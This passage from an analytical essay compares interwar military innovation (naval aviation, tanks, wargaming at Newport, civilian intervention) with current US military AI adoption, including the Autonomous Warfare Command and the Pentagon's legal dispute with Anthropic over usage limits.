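| German tanks | Yes, from the mid-1930s | Yes, in mixed divisions | Ten panzer divisions |

The specialists needed careers of their own, or the good ones would leave. They also needed regular, unavoidable contact with the rest of the force, or they would develop a way of fighting that was separate from everyone else's. The American navy and the German army met both conditions.

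This pattern comes from only five cases and was found after the results were known, and the cases also differed in other ways. The US Navy, for example, expected to fight across the Pacific, where land-based aircraft often could not reach, so it needed carriers more than a navy that expected to fight near Europe. The pattern is useful for deciding which questions to ask about a new organisation, but it does not support a confident forecast.

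### Are the innovators just the people who turned out to be right?

Critics of research on military innovation say it selects cases by outcome. Scholars usually count a change as innovation only if the force fought better afterwards, so they exclude failed changes before looking for causes. *All the Ships that Never Sank*, a 2020 conference paper, argues more generally that severe selection bias undermines the literature.

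Moffett is a good example of the trouble, because someone writing in 1930 could not have been sure whether his aircraft carriers or his airships would prove visionary. He backed both, and his bureau developed both. The airships were giant rigid craft that launched and recovered their own fighters. In April 1933 one of them, the *Akron*, crashed in a storm off New Jersey and killed 73 people, including Moffett. Her sister ship *Macon* went down two years later, and the navy's big airship programme ended.

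The best reply is to test the theory against the failures too. The British Tank Corps had a promotion path, and the RAF's bomber men in effect had a whole service devoted to theirs. Both forces changed a great deal, and both went to war with doctrine that was badly wrong. So a promotion path is decent evidence that a force will change substantially, but not much evidence either way about whether the change will be an improvement. This claim is more modest than the one Rosen's admirers usually make for him, but it still holds when the failures are counted, and it fits Kuo's argument that innovation can do harm.

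The promotion path for naval aviators came before carriers had proved themselves in battle, so it can't have been a reward for victory. The law on commands passed in 1926, the navy's first two large carriers joined the fleet at the end of 1927, and no carrier fought another until 1942. But political strength could have produced both the promotion path and the carriers. Congress passed the law on the advice of a board that President Coolidge had appointed in 1925, during a public row over air power, so naval aviators already had powerful friends.

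### The Pentagon's AI office

In AI, the nearest American equivalent of Moffett's bureau was the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, which the Pentagon set up in 2021 as the equal of its research and information-technology offices. In August 2025 officials moved it under research and engineering, calling the move a step towards a "uniform, AI-first push" and promising that it would add no layers of review.

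Plumb and Horowitz (2025), in *Is the Pentagon Slowing Artificial Intelligence Adoption?*, predicted the reverse: the services would take the move as a sign that AI was still an experiment, and AI projects would go back into the slow budget process that had held them up before. They pointed to a command-and-control programme that the office had taken to a basic working version in eighteen months and to worldwide use six months later. Plumb used to run the office and Horowitz was a senior Pentagon official, so they were defending something they had worked for, but they also knew how it operated.

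The broad version of their prediction has not held up. GenAI.mil opened less than four months after the move and spread quickly, so whatever else the reorganisation did, it did not stop the Pentagon from distributing AI tools in bulk.

A narrower version of this explanation may hold up better, and naval aviation shows why. During and just after the Second World War, the navy took most policy-making away from Moffett's old bureau and left it mainly with buying aircraft and setting research. Hone and colleagues found that the bureau's officers then thought less about how aviators would operate and more about getting high-performance aircraft. The navy could manage this because the policy work had gone to the central staff of its senior admiral, where aviators by then had strong influence. The Pentagon moved its AI office towards research but made no comparable transfer of policy work to the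 people who run operations. A research office can supply an excellent agent, but somebody else has to decide how a brigade's operations officer should use it. Even before the move, the AI office lacked the bureau's influence over training and promotion.

### A command for drones

On 30 September 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, proposed an Autonomous Warfare Command to pull the military's scattered drone efforts together under a four-star officer. Two months later, on 30 November, the officials in charge of the project sent round a one-page memo of deadlines. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reported its contents:

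- instructions to the services on career fields for robotics, due by 4 December
- talks with Congress on buying powers and "service-like authorities", by 31 December
- a nominee for commander, by 7 January 2027
- a first working capability, by 1 October 2027

"Service-like authorities" probably means powers like those of US Special Operations Command, which has its own budget and buys its own specialist equipment, while the army, navy, air force and marines still promote its people. The Replicator programme illustrates the case for such powers. Announced in 2023, it was supposed to deliver thousands of cheap autonomous systems within two years, but by August 2025 it had delivered hundreds. It had no budget line of its own, a committee drawn from the services picked the aircraft, and one office managed the aircraft for its main drone while another managed the munition. This account comes from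 Steckler (2026), *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military*, a Carnegie Endowment paper by a former army aviation officer who interviewed two of the officials involved.

Rosen would look for early attention to careers. The milestones Vincent lists would create career fields, but none reserves a command for the people who enter them, which is the provision that made the 1926 law effective. Haelig's older essay, *Contemporary American Military Innovation*, treated the Air Force's two new drone career fields as a sign of the kind of change Rosen describes. Without reserved commands, it is a weak sign, because officers can stay in a career field until they retire as majors.

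Posen would look at the services. *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss 'generational change' of Autonomous Warfare Command* (Myers and Tucker, 2026) reports that each is to have its own component of the new command. Components could give drone specialists the regular contact with other arms that British tank officers lacked. They could also let each service keep its drones and people and carry on as before under an extra headquarters. The memo seems to allow for some difficulty, since it notes that if Congress passes no law, the secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary". The Armored Force began in much the same way in 1940, without legislation.

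All of this mainly concerns drones. The command's approved mission is to build and sustain large numbers of affordable unmanned systems and adapt them quickly in war. An agent that drafts a brigade's orders is not an unmanned system in that sense, and the published plans don't make the new command responsible for it.

### What changes hands with the Shadow

In one of Steckler's drone cases, the machine stayed the same while its owner changed. The Shadow was a mid-sized army drone that infantry brigades had used for years to watch the ground ahead of them. From 2014 the army put it under aviation units and paired it with Apache attack helicopters. A former operator who saw both arrangements told Steckler that the infantry saw it as a "valued asset" and the aviators saw it as "just a liability". Infantry officers wanted to see over the next hill and had few other ways to do it. Apache crews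 already had better sensors, and the drone was slow to launch and couldn't fly in weather that a helicopter could.

Steckler served in one of those Apache squadrons, which the army named the best aviation battalion of 2021, partly for persisting with the pairing. By then, units were leaving their Shadows at home when they deployed. The army kept the scheme until 2025 and was still publishing papers in praise of it in 2024. Posen's theory covers the early period, when aviators treated a drone as an accessory for helicopters. It fits the later period less well, because once the army had committed itself, the new arrangement became a routine as hard to change as any other. The drone's age and design were also part of the problem, so ownership is not the whole explanation.

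Steckler sorts the obstacles to military AI into eight groups: technical limits, culture, bureaucracy, politics, industry, testing, integration into units, and the time that human approvals take. Software agents avoid some of these because they don't have to be mass-produced, cost less to test than aircraft, and need lighter approvals when nothing lethal is involved. They still face the obstacles of culture and integration. Steckler expects senior officers to differ considerably in their willingness to hand over decisions, even though AI is already common in planning and intelligence work.

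Career paths look weak as well. The army has created one for AI officers, but Steckler thinks its graduate-level entry requirements will yield too few people. He also reports that soldiers who went through the army's AI scholar programme have had worse promotion results than the army at large. War Room (2025), the US Army War College's online journal, partly blames uniform promotion timetables, which have tended to ignore specialist skills in favour of traditional ones. Neither source discusses officers who run agents as part of a normal staff job. These officers have no path of their own, and it isn't clear that they need one. The navy's method with King and Halsey would suit them better. The army would require some proven skill with agents before anyone could become a brigade's operations officer or chief of staff.

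### Agents inside headquarters

No branch of the American military owns staff work. A headquarters borrows its officers from the infantry, artillery, logistics and other branches, then sends them back. The German army treated staff officers as a corps with its own selection and careers, which gave planning methods an owner, but American forces have nothing quite like it.

Canter (2026), a former action officer, describes the result at the Pentagon in *Automating the Action Officer*. Canter finds that action officers, the staff who do the Pentagon's daily paperwork, have essentially the same duties as in 1956. They still prepare charts, papers and briefings and get other offices to agree. Software that could help already exists, but Canter argues that the Pentagon lacks the shared concepts and guidance to use it widely, and that if some teams automate while others don't, offices that depend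 on each other will work at very different speeds. The GenAI.mil figures are compatible with this account, because two million people can use a tool to write the same memos a little faster without their duties changing.

If Posen is right, headquarters will add agents to their existing sections, such as an intelligence agent for the intelligence section and a supply agent for the supply section, and will divide the rules for agents the same way. At the bridge, the brigade's intelligence agent could send up a drone that the intelligence officer controls, but it could not move the engineers' boats, because the engineer would want a say. The officer who used to sign off a kind of work will check the agent that does it, and nobody in particular will check the combined plan. Sections will probably trust an agent that saves them typing sooner than one that makes judgments for them.

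That would leave out much of what an agent could do. Switching the attack to the upstream crossing involves engineers, artillery, intelligence and supply at once, and a commander would gain most from an agent that could rearrange all of them in minutes. On this theory, forces will permit that kind of delegation last, whatever the technology can do. Rosen would add that it will come sooner in a force where some general has built a reputation by using agents and is promoting colonels who have done the same.

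Some office will still have to look after the agents, most likely whoever runs the network, which is usually the signals branch. Signallers would judge the agents by the standards of their own trade, as infantrymen did with tanks. They would ask whether the agents were secure and stayed online, which matters, but they would have no special reason to ask whether the agents' plans were any good.

An agent with authority over several sections' resources would be strong evidence against the bureaucratic explanation if the force had created no new owner or senior sponsor for it. So would two armies that wrote the same rules despite very different ownership. The explanation could also be tested against doctrinal lag in a brigade whose officers already share a single agent across all their sections. If rules ratify habits, as doctrinal lag implies, the first detailed rules will let the officers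 keep sharing it, but if rules follow ownership, each section will get its own agent.

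## The civil-military explanation: when politicians intervene

Politicians have already appeared briefly in the interwar cases, in the American law on carrier commands and the British decision to return naval aviation to the navy. They are central to the second half of Posen's theory. He argued that large armed forces change little when left alone, but that a rising threat from abroad leads civilians to intervene.

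In quiet years ministers have few reasons to study doctrine, which is technical and often secret, and officers do not welcome their interest. Once war looks likely, a bad doctrine could lose the country its independence, so ministers start asking how the military plans to fight. They also know things a service may ignore, such as what the treasury can afford and which allies will fight. Posen expected their pressure to change doctrine and bring it closer to national policy.

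A minister can't write a tank manual, though, so he needs an officer who already wants the change and knows enough to design it. *The Innovation Imperative* (Small Wars Journal, 2025), by two US Army officers, treats this partnership between a politician and a military "maverick" as the core of Posen's model.

### The minister who wanted fighters

The best-known interwar case involves Sir Thomas Inskip, a lawyer whom the British prime minister made Minister for Co-ordination of Defence in March 1936. In the autumn of 1937 the Air Staff, the RAF's planners, asked for a home force of 1,442 bombers and 532 fighters. The Treasury, which wanted to hold all defence spending to about £1.5 billion over five years, said the country could not pay for it.

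In December Inskip rejected the plan's premise that Britain had to be able to hit Germany as hard as Germany could hit Britain. Germany was short of raw materials and would have to win quickly. Britain could draw on its trade and empire, so its chances would improve the longer a war lasted. The RAF's first job was therefore to prevent a knockout in the opening weeks, and fighters did that more cheaply than bombers. Lord Swinton, the air minister, objected, but the cabinet backed Inskip on 22 December.

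Nearly everything in this case fits Posen's explanation. Germany was rearming, and a civilian who could see the whole budget overruled the RAF on its purpose. But his decision changed the RAF's expansion plans less than the story's fame suggests.

| Plan | Date | Home bombers | Home fighters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scheme J (Air Staff request) | Autumn 1937 | 1,442 | 532 |
| Scheme L | April 1938 | 1,352 | 608 |
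| Scheme M | November 1938 | 1,360 | 800 |

From the first plan to the second, the number of bombers fell by 6 per cent and the number of fighters rose by 14 per cent. The larger jump in fighters came after the Munich crisis of September 1938, but the bombers planned then were heavier types that could carry far more. The order of spending changed more than the totals. In November 1938 the cabinet paid for the fighters but approved only enough bomber orders to keep the factories from laying people off.

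Rosen replies in *Winning the Next War* that the RAF had built the fighter defence before politicians pressed for it. The Air Ministry drew up requirements for eight-gun fighters in 1934 and set up the committee of scientists whose work led to radar. In June 1936 it ordered 600 Hurricanes and 310 Spitfires, and the next month it created Fighter Command. The first Hurricanes reached a squadron in December 1937, the month Inskip made his case, and work on the control system that would direct them was well under way. Hugh Dowding, Fighter Command's first chief and the obvious candidate for Posen's maverick, was not much of an outsider. He had been the Air Council's member for research since 1930, which makes him more like Moffett than Fuller.

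Rosen is right about the timing. Inskip could not have moved money towards modern fighters in 1937 if nobody had designed them in 1934. But "before politicians pressed for it" goes too far, because ministers had already steered rearmament money towards home air defence in 1934, with Neville Chamberlain, then the chancellor, pushing hardest. A committee of ministers and outside advisers, which Churchill joined, also followed the radar work from 1935. It seems fairest to credit the service with creating the choice and the ministers with shifting the balance towards fighters. Bombing doctrine did not change. Inskip asked how many bombers Britain could afford, but not whether they could find their targets, the question Butt answered in 1941.

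Posen's other pairing, Hitler and Guderian, is a weaker example. Guderian's memoirs describe Hitler exclaiming at a demonstration of light tanks that this was what he needed. But the army already had its combined-arms doctrine, and its own chiefs approved the first panzer divisions. Hitler mostly provided money and pushed for speed.

France had the rising threat, the interested politician and the maverick officer with a plan that this explanation calls for, but the plan was not adopted. In 1934 Charles de Gaulle, then a lieutenant colonel, proposed a professional armoured force of 100,000 men. Paul Reynaud, a conservative deputy, took the idea to parliament in March 1935, the month in which Hitler announced the return of conscription. The proposal failed after the war minister, himself a general, answered that a country that had spent billions on a fortified barrier would hardly go out in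 front of it looking for adventure.

### Why France said no

The American political scientist Elizabeth Kier gives a reason in *Imagining War* (1997). French politicians' arguments about the army were mostly about domestic politics. The left remembered the coup of 1851 and the Dreyfus affair, and feared that long-serving professionals would obey their generals against the republic. It wanted an army of short-term conscripts. Much of the right wanted professionals, partly to keep order. Parliament cut compulsory service to two years in 1921, eighteen months in 1923 and one year in 1928.

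French officers believed that men with a year's training could hold prepared positions and follow a timetable, but could not be trusted to attack on their own initiative. Kier stresses that this was a belief, and that another army might have trained the same recruits for something bolder or built a small professional spearhead alongside them. Politicians set the one-year limit, and the army's culture, meaning the assumptions its officers had learned to take for granted, led them to see a defensive doctrine as the only sensible response. De Gaulle's plan for 100,000 professionals with tanks was opposed both by the left, which saw the force as a means for a coup, and by the generals, who thought it would split the army in two and strip the conscript divisions of their best men.

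The timing poses some problems for Kier's argument. The French manual of 1921 already put firepower and tight control first, when conscripts still served two years, and the doctrine did not change after parliament restored two-year service in 1935. Kier can reply that French war plans in the 1920s still included an advance into Germany, and that by 1935 the army was set in its defensive habits. But that reply relies more on culture and less on conscription, and the memory of some 1.4 million French dead would have encouraged caution under any conscription law. Her argument seems stronger on why the army could not change its doctrine in the 1930s than on why it adopted that doctrine in the first place.

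### Budgets and promotions

Civilians can shape a force without waiting for a crisis. In *Political Institutions and Military Change* (1994), Deborah Avant argues that officers respond to whoever controls budgets and promotions, and come to prefer the kind of war those people have rewarded. Her cases are the British army in South Africa and Malaya and the American army in Vietnam, so applying her argument to interwar machines extends it.

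In Britain the cabinet normally commands a majority in Parliament, so officers in practice answer to one authority. In the United States the president and Congress share control, and an officer who dislikes an instruction from one can seek help from the other. The American disputes over air power largely fit her argument. Billy Mitchell took his campaign for a separate air force to Congress and the newspapers, and naval aviators got their command rules written into law, so later admirals could not quietly drop them. Shared control made it hard for anyone to impose an idea on everybody, whether the idea was good or bad.

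### Stalin and the tank corps

The Soviet case shows what a single political leader can do. In 1930 Mikhail Tukhachevsky, a leading Red Army commander, proposed building tanks and aircraft in enormous numbers. Stalin dismissed the plan, but he apologised to Tukhachevsky in writing in 1932, when Soviet factories were already building tanks by the thousand. By the mid-1930s the Red Army had large tank formations, paratroops and probably the most advanced written doctrine of any force. Its 1936 field regulations taught deep operations, in which aircraft and artillery hit the full depth of the enemy's positions at once while tanks drove through a gap into the rear.

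In June 1937, after a secret trial, Stalin had Tukhachevsky and seven other senior commanders shot. Over the next year and a half the security police arrested two more of the army's five marshals and most of its army and corps commanders. About 35,000 officers lost their posts in 1937 and 1938, and roughly 11,000 of them later returned to service. In November 1939 the army broke up its tank corps. It began hurriedly rebuilding them after France fell, but they were still half-formed when Germany invaded in June 1941.

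Historians disagree about how much of this the purge caused. Soviet officers had also drawn discouraging lessons from tank fighting in Spain, and the tank corps had moved badly in Poland. An army that grew several times over between 1937 and 1941 would have been short of trained officers anyway. The ideas also survived the purge. Zhukov used something close to deep operations against the Japanese in August 1939, and the Red Army returned to the doctrine later in the war with great success. But the purge killed most of the people who understood the ideas best and made their writings dangerous to quote.

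This case is awkward for Posen's theory. The threat was rising and Stalin, a civilian, intervened energetically, yet the army got worse. He seems to have feared his officers more than he valued their knowledge, a motive closer to the French left's than to Inskip's. A theory of civilian intervention therefore has to account for what the civilian fears.

### "Any lawful use"

American civilians intervened in military AI three times in the first half of 2026. The first intervention was Hegseth's strategy memo of 9 January, which set out to make the Pentagon, now called the Department of War, "AI-first" (Department of War, 2026). One of its seven leading projects is to develop agents for battle management and decision support, "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". Hegseth told the Pentagon's AI office to get new commercial models to users within 30 days of their public release. A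 monthly board may waive any requirement that isn't in law. Future funding will depend mainly on measures of use and mission impact, and exercises that make no real use of AI face a review of their funding. Hegseth wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment."

The memo also gave officials 180 days, until 8 July, to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services. A supplier that signs cannot forbid a use that the law allows.

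The argument for all this is that the department had been too slow. *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power* (Annett and Giordano, 2026) reports Emil Michael as saying that it had historically under-deployed AI. Defense One (2026) noted that people generally see the memo's attack on barriers to data sharing, together with its open technical standards, as good for start-ups. There is also a democratic argument that laws and elected officials, not a software company's terms of service, should decide what a military may do. Annett and Giordano, who work at the Pentagon's National Defense University, worry about the pace and write that competition can wear down an institution's tolerance for deep evaluation and debate.

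GenAI.mil's growth shows that the push for use has worked. It is less clear how many contracts now contain the clause, but one supplier faced the demand long before July.

### The Anthropic dispute

The Pentagon was using Anthropic's Claude models. The company had loosened its terms for national security customers but still prohibited using the models for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) recounts what followed, drawing on a later court opinion. On 24 February Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and gave him until the 27th to accept all lawful uses. Anthropic refused on the 26th. On 3 March Hegseth formally determined that Claude was a supply chain risk, a label the government can use to shut a company out of defence contracts. Three days later the department's chief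 information officer ordered Anthropic's products removed from its systems within 180 days. By then Trump had told all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth had barred defence contractors from dealing with the company at all.

The Pentagon objected to depending on a model with limits chosen by its maker, because the model might stop working in the middle of an operation and the department no longer trusted the maker. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic replied that AI is not yet reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that domestic surveillance violates fundamental rights. Anthropic also said the government was punishing it for its opinions. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* records a further complaint, that the department wanted to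 keep receiving Claude for up to six months while forbidding other contractors to use it. Former service secretaries and retired senior officers were among those who filed briefs supporting the company, so the dispute did not simply set the military against the technology industry.

Hegseth had used two different laws, and the courts split. In August a federal judge in San Francisco, Rita Lin, struck down the designation under one of them as unlawful retaliation and blocked the government-wide ban and the order to contractors. She found no meaningful threat to national security in the company's products, according to Kelley (2026), *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*. The court wrote of the government's evidence for its actions, "The record is slim" (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, *Order on Cross Motions for Summary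 Judgment*, 2026).

On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the designation under the other law by two votes to one. The majority thought the Pentagon's fear was reasonable, citing "the deeply sobering prospect of overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly". It also rejected the claim of retaliation. The Pentagon can therefore keep Claude out of its own supply chain, while the wider bans remain blocked. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, which was still open in November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thinks the full court will probably take the case, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

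The Pentagon and the company both built their case on the model's unpredictability. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that at the hearing in May, Judge Gregory Katsas called the model unpredictable and Judge Neomi Rao called it "a fundamental black box". The judges took this as a reason to let the Pentagon drop the company as a supplier, but it is just as good a reason for the company to refuse to let the model choose whom to kill. A contract clause would not prevent the kind of failure either side fears. If the agent at the bridge stops halfway through rewriting the orders for the upstream crossing, some battalions will have new instructions and others old ones, and men may drown, which is what the Pentagon fears. If the agent has the river's depth wrong and does not stop, every battalion gets the same bad order, which is closer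 to what the company fears.

### The June memorandum

On 5 June Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which replaced the Biden administration's equivalent. It requires that no company be able to disable, degrade or secretly modify an AI system the military depends on. Agencies must end contracts with firms that repeatedly act against the new policy, though they can grant waivers of up to a year. The law firm Crowell & Moring, in a note to clients titled *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* (2026), interprets this as aimed at AI companies that want to limit how the government uses their products.

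Trump also gave the Pentagon 90 days to rewrite Directive 3000.09, its policy on autonomous weapons, and told it to review the text every year after that. The Pentagon had issued the directive in 2012 and updated it only in 2023. The deadline was 3 September, and it is unclear whether a new version exists. Another order, due the same day, probably matters more for agents in a headquarters. It told officials to produce a general policy on governing AI in national security systems, which would cover software that has no connection to weapons.

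*White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), by the privacy group EPIC, accuses the administration of paying lip service to constitutional rights. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) more mildly describes a shift from putting governance first to putting adoption first. The memorandum does contain some caution. Trump told agencies to use only reliable, controllable AI and ordered standard testing methods within 120 days. Commanders remain accountable for keeping their use of AI within civil liberties and privacy law.

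Congress then did what Avant would expect of a second master. Five days after Trump signed, the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a bill that would write rules on human judgment into law, while the House version leaves more to the Pentagon (Liang 2026, *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*). Field (2026), in *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA*, sees both bills as partly an effort to check the Pentagon's power over policy. The Senate bill would also restrict some officials' travel until they meet set objectives. Field notes that some lawmakers regard Hegseth's dismissals of senior officers as political. Dismissing a general is far less severe than shooting one, but Avant's theory implies that it still teaches the remaining officers what is safe to say.

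### A supplier that sets conditions

No interwar minister had to deal with terms like Anthropic's. In 1930 the Soviet Union bought a light tank and the licence to build it from the British firm Vickers, and went on to make about 10,000 of its own version. Vickers had no say in where the Soviet Union used them. Interwar governments did worry about suppliers, but mainly about price, late delivery and sales to enemies. A firm could refuse an order, but it could not change how a tank behaved after delivery.

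An AI company can keep control over its product by forbidding uses in the contract, training the model to refuse certain requests, or, where it runs or updates the model itself, altering or withdrawing it. "Any lawful use" addresses the contract, and the June rule against disabling or secretly modifying a system addresses withdrawal. Training is harder to address, because the same training may produce both a refusal that a customer resents and a safeguard that keeps the model from following a mistaken order.

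Johansen and Kruck (2025), in *The competence–control trade-off in military AI innovation*, offer a theory that fits the Pentagon's confrontation with Anthropic better than any drawn from the interwar years. The more freedom a state gives private experts, the more it gains from their skill and the less it controls them. When technology moves fast and rivals press hard, Johansen and Kruck expect governments to turn to strict, binding rules with penalties, and to lose some access to expertise as a result. Their theory, published four months before the confrontation, describes the events well, since the Pentagon now has firmer terms and one fewer leading supplier. They also expect dissatisfaction to bring further reforms, so neither the clause nor the blacklisting should be taken as final.

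### Civilians in a hurry

Posen's theory is right about what prompts civilians to intervene. Hegseth and Trump both justify their orders by competition with rivals, and civilians are plainly the ones pushing. The rest of the theory fits less well. In Posen's account, civilians correct officers who cling to a familiar way of fighting, but Hegseth mostly set out to override testing, security approval and contracting, much of it done by other civilians, and later a supplier. GenAI.mil spread so fast that it is hard to argue the uniformed services were refusing AI. Hegseth also has no obvious maverick officer advising him. His technical advice comes from officials such as Michael and, increasingly, from companies.

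The roles have also partly reversed since 1937. The service then wanted more of an offensive weapon it had barely tested, and the minister asked what it was for. In 2026 it is the minister who wants more, and wants it sooner. Senators, judges and the occasional supplier now ask the questions Inskip asked. The Pentagon's testing office would be a natural place to ask them, but Liang reports that this year's budget request cut its funding by two-thirds.

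Haste may still be right. Germany rearmed quickly and won in 1940, and a force that waits for perfect evidence about agents may face an enemy that did not wait. But haste helped Germany because its doctrine was already good, and nobody can yet say the same of the doctrine for using agents in a headquarters.

If civilians are the main force, the outer limit on what an agent may decide will be close to whatever the law allows, and tighter limits will come from commanders or Congress. The military will tend to rely on agents more than their accuracy justifies, because the people who allocate funding measure how much agents are used. Commanders will still have the formal duty to check the agents' work, though they may have had little say in choosing the model. The rules will probably also change more with administrations than with evidence.

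Kier's argument applies to the rules that officers write for themselves inside those limits. French generals concluded that men with a year's training could fight safely only under central control. A general who assumes that today's inexperienced battalion planners can't judge an agent's work may require approval from above at every step, as in the French methodical battle, or may let the agent's judgment replace theirs. The general could instead train the planners until they can challenge the agent's work, but the January memo's 30-day deadline for new models leaves them little time to learn any one model.

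## Wargames and exercises as an explanation

In peacetime, ministers and admirals can't know whether a new way of fighting will work. Forces between the wars tried to find out through wargames, which are simulated conflicts whose outcome depends on the players' decisions, and through exercises with real ships and troops. A third explanation of the interwar differences is that forces adapted better when they gamed honestly, meaning that somebody played the enemy to win and senior officers acted on results they disliked.

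The best evidence comes from the US Navy. For *Winning a Future War* (2017), which the navy's history office commissioned, Friedman examined all the surviving games of the senior course at the Naval War College in Newport, Rhode Island. The book credits gaming with an enormous and perhaps decisive part in preparing the fleet that won the Pacific War. Newport students played both sides, and umpires judged the fighting by rules that filled 110 pages by 1923. In *Wargaming the Pacific* (2026), an online discussion from the Hoover Institution, Friedman says that in British games, and he suspects in Japanese ones, players instead carried out their own plan and looked for faults in it.

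### From Newport to the Langley

In January and February 1924 a class played a wargame in which Blue, the American side, had to get a convoy from Guam to the Philippines, and Orange, which stood for Japan, had to stop it. Each side had one carrier, and Blue also had dozens of fighters on tankers and battleships. Orange's first strike lost eight of its twelve bombers and hit nothing. The next day Blue's aircraft found the Orange carrier and dropped 66 bombs. Eight hit and wrecked the flight deck, so the Orange aircraft still in the air had nowhere to land.

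Blue won control of the air, but 17 of its fighters ran out of fuel and fell into the sea while waiting to land, because the rules allowed only one landing every two minutes. Captain Harris Laning, who ran the college's tactics department, pointed out that a fleet would need to bring a great many aircraft because it could not easily replace them during a campaign so far from home.

Nobody had set up the game to test carriers. Laning was a surface officer, and Friedman thinks probably none of the players was a pilot. Blue's air commander was almost certainly Captain Joseph Reeves, whose student thesis dealt with battleship gunnery. Reeves took over the tactics department after graduating. In a game played by the class of 1925, two large American carriers met six small British ones that together carried about as many aircraft. Both American flight decks and four of the six British ones were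 wrecked, so only the British still had working carriers. Players learned from such games to do as much damage as possible with the first strike, since they might not get a second.

Reeves left Newport in the summer of 1925, took a short course for aviation observers, and became commander of the battle fleet's aircraft squadrons. His command was mostly the eight aircraft on the *Langley*, a converted coal ship and the navy's only carrier. The crew had to move each aircraft down to the hangar before the next one could land. In December 1925 the ship needed 35 minutes to recover and stow ten aircraft, which the navy considered excellent.

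Reeves gave his pilots a long questionnaire, the "Thousand and One Questions", and told them he meant to raise the number of aircraft on the *Langley* to fourteen and then higher. They already found the small deck dangerous and resented being told to take more risks by a man who couldn't fly. The main solution was a wire barrier across the deck. Arresting gear stopped each aircraft short of the barrier, and the crew then parked it on the far side, where the barrier protected it from the next one to land. The *Langley* had a barrier by June 1926. By August it could land an aircraft every 90 seconds, and Reeves was planning for 28 aircraft. It later operated as many as 42.

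A carrier's aircraft must all land before the last one runs out of fuel, so the most it can have in the air is roughly the time available for landing divided by the interval between landings. For aircraft with two hours of fuel, the two-minute interval in the rules gives a limit of 60 aircraft. The *Langley*'s interval in December 1925, three and a half minutes, gives 34, and a 90-second interval gives 80. Real limits were much lower, because aircraft use most of their fuel on their missions and the ship needs room to park them.

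Newport then changed its rules to match what the fleet could do. From 1929 players could keep half of a carrier's aircraft on deck while launching or landing others, and could launch a torpedo bomber every 15 seconds instead of every two minutes. The 1933 rules cut the daytime landing interval to 30 seconds. The strongest part of Friedman's case is this exchange, in which students found a problem in a game, a ship's crew worked on it, and the next class played with updated rules.

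### Why numbers matter, and when massing does

Suppose that each attacking aircraft has a probability of 0.1 of hitting a carrier, which is close to the rate of eight hits from 66 bombs in 1924, and that three hits put the carrier out of action. Fourteen aircraft would then score 1.4 hits on average, and 42 would score 4.2. The chance of at least three hits rises even faster, from about 16 to about 80 per cent.

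That supports having more aircraft, but it doesn't by itself support sending them together, because without losses three raids of 14 would also average 4.2 hits in total. Sending them together helps if the defenders can shoot down eight aircraft in any one raid, as Blue's fighters did in 1924.

| Attack | Aircraft that get through | Expected hits | Chance of at least three hits |
|---|---|---|---|
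| One raid of 14, no losses | 14 | 1.4 | 16% |
| One raid of 42, no losses | 42 | 4.2 | 80% |
| Three raids of 14, eight lost in each | 18 | 1.8 | 27% |
| One raid of 42, eight lost | 34 | 3.4 | 67% |

The carrier can also launch its own strike between raids, which makes three small raids worse still. But if all 42 aircraft are on one ship, one successful attack can leave them without a deck, as happened to the Americans in the 1925 game. The college argued for years about how to balance the strength of a large raid against this risk. It never had solid figures for the probabilities, and Laning warned in 1931 that nobody could be sure what aircraft would achieve until the navy understood anti-aircraft fire and air combat better.

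### The Fleet Problems

The navy tested these ideas at sea in large annual exercises called Fleet Problems. The ninth, in January 1929, was the first for the carriers *Lexington* and *Saratoga*. The Naval History and Heritage Command's *Fleet Problem IX* lists each at over 33,000 tons, with more than 80 aircraft and a top speed of 33 knots. In a mock attack on the Panama Canal, the *Saratoga* left the slower ships behind, approached overnight with a single cruiser and launched about 70 aircraft before dawn. The umpires ruled that the aircraft had destroyed the locks they attacked and that the defenders had sunk the *Saratoga* later that day.

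So a fast carrier could do great damage on its own but was very vulnerable afterwards. *Carrier Evolution VI* reprints a passage Reeves wrote that year on the "vital importance of continuously operating with the Fleet the maximum number of aircraft".

Two years later the navy had to choose its next carriers. Some officers wanted a ship to stay with the battleships and keep their spotting aircraft in the air. Laning, by then president of the college, argued instead for ships fast enough to operate alone. In a game from 1931–32, five carriers had stayed near their own battleships, and enemy scouting forces had surprised them and damaged all five flight decks. The result was the *Yorktown* and the *Enterprise*, whose crews could patch the light wooden decks after a bomb hit. Forrest Sherman, then a lieutenant at the college, had asked for quickly repairable decks in 1926. The *Enterprise* fought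 in nearly every major Pacific battle partly because it had one.

At the battle of Midway in June 1942, three American carriers had about as many aircraft as four Japanese ones. Friedman traces this to the deck parking that Reeves introduced on the *Langley*, and through Reeves to the 1924 game.

### Games that misled

Newport itself got some things wrong. Because players in the mid-1920s kept losing flight decks, the college favoured many small carriers over a few large ones. The navy designed the *Ranger* on that reasoning, giving up speed and armour to carry more aircraft. More games and the 1929 exercise corrected the mistake, and by 1931, before the ship was finished, the design had fallen out of favour, but the navy still got the ship. William Sims, the college's president after the First World War, used gaming results to argue that the 1922 naval treaty was a bad deal for America,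 but he had overestimated the power of British guns.

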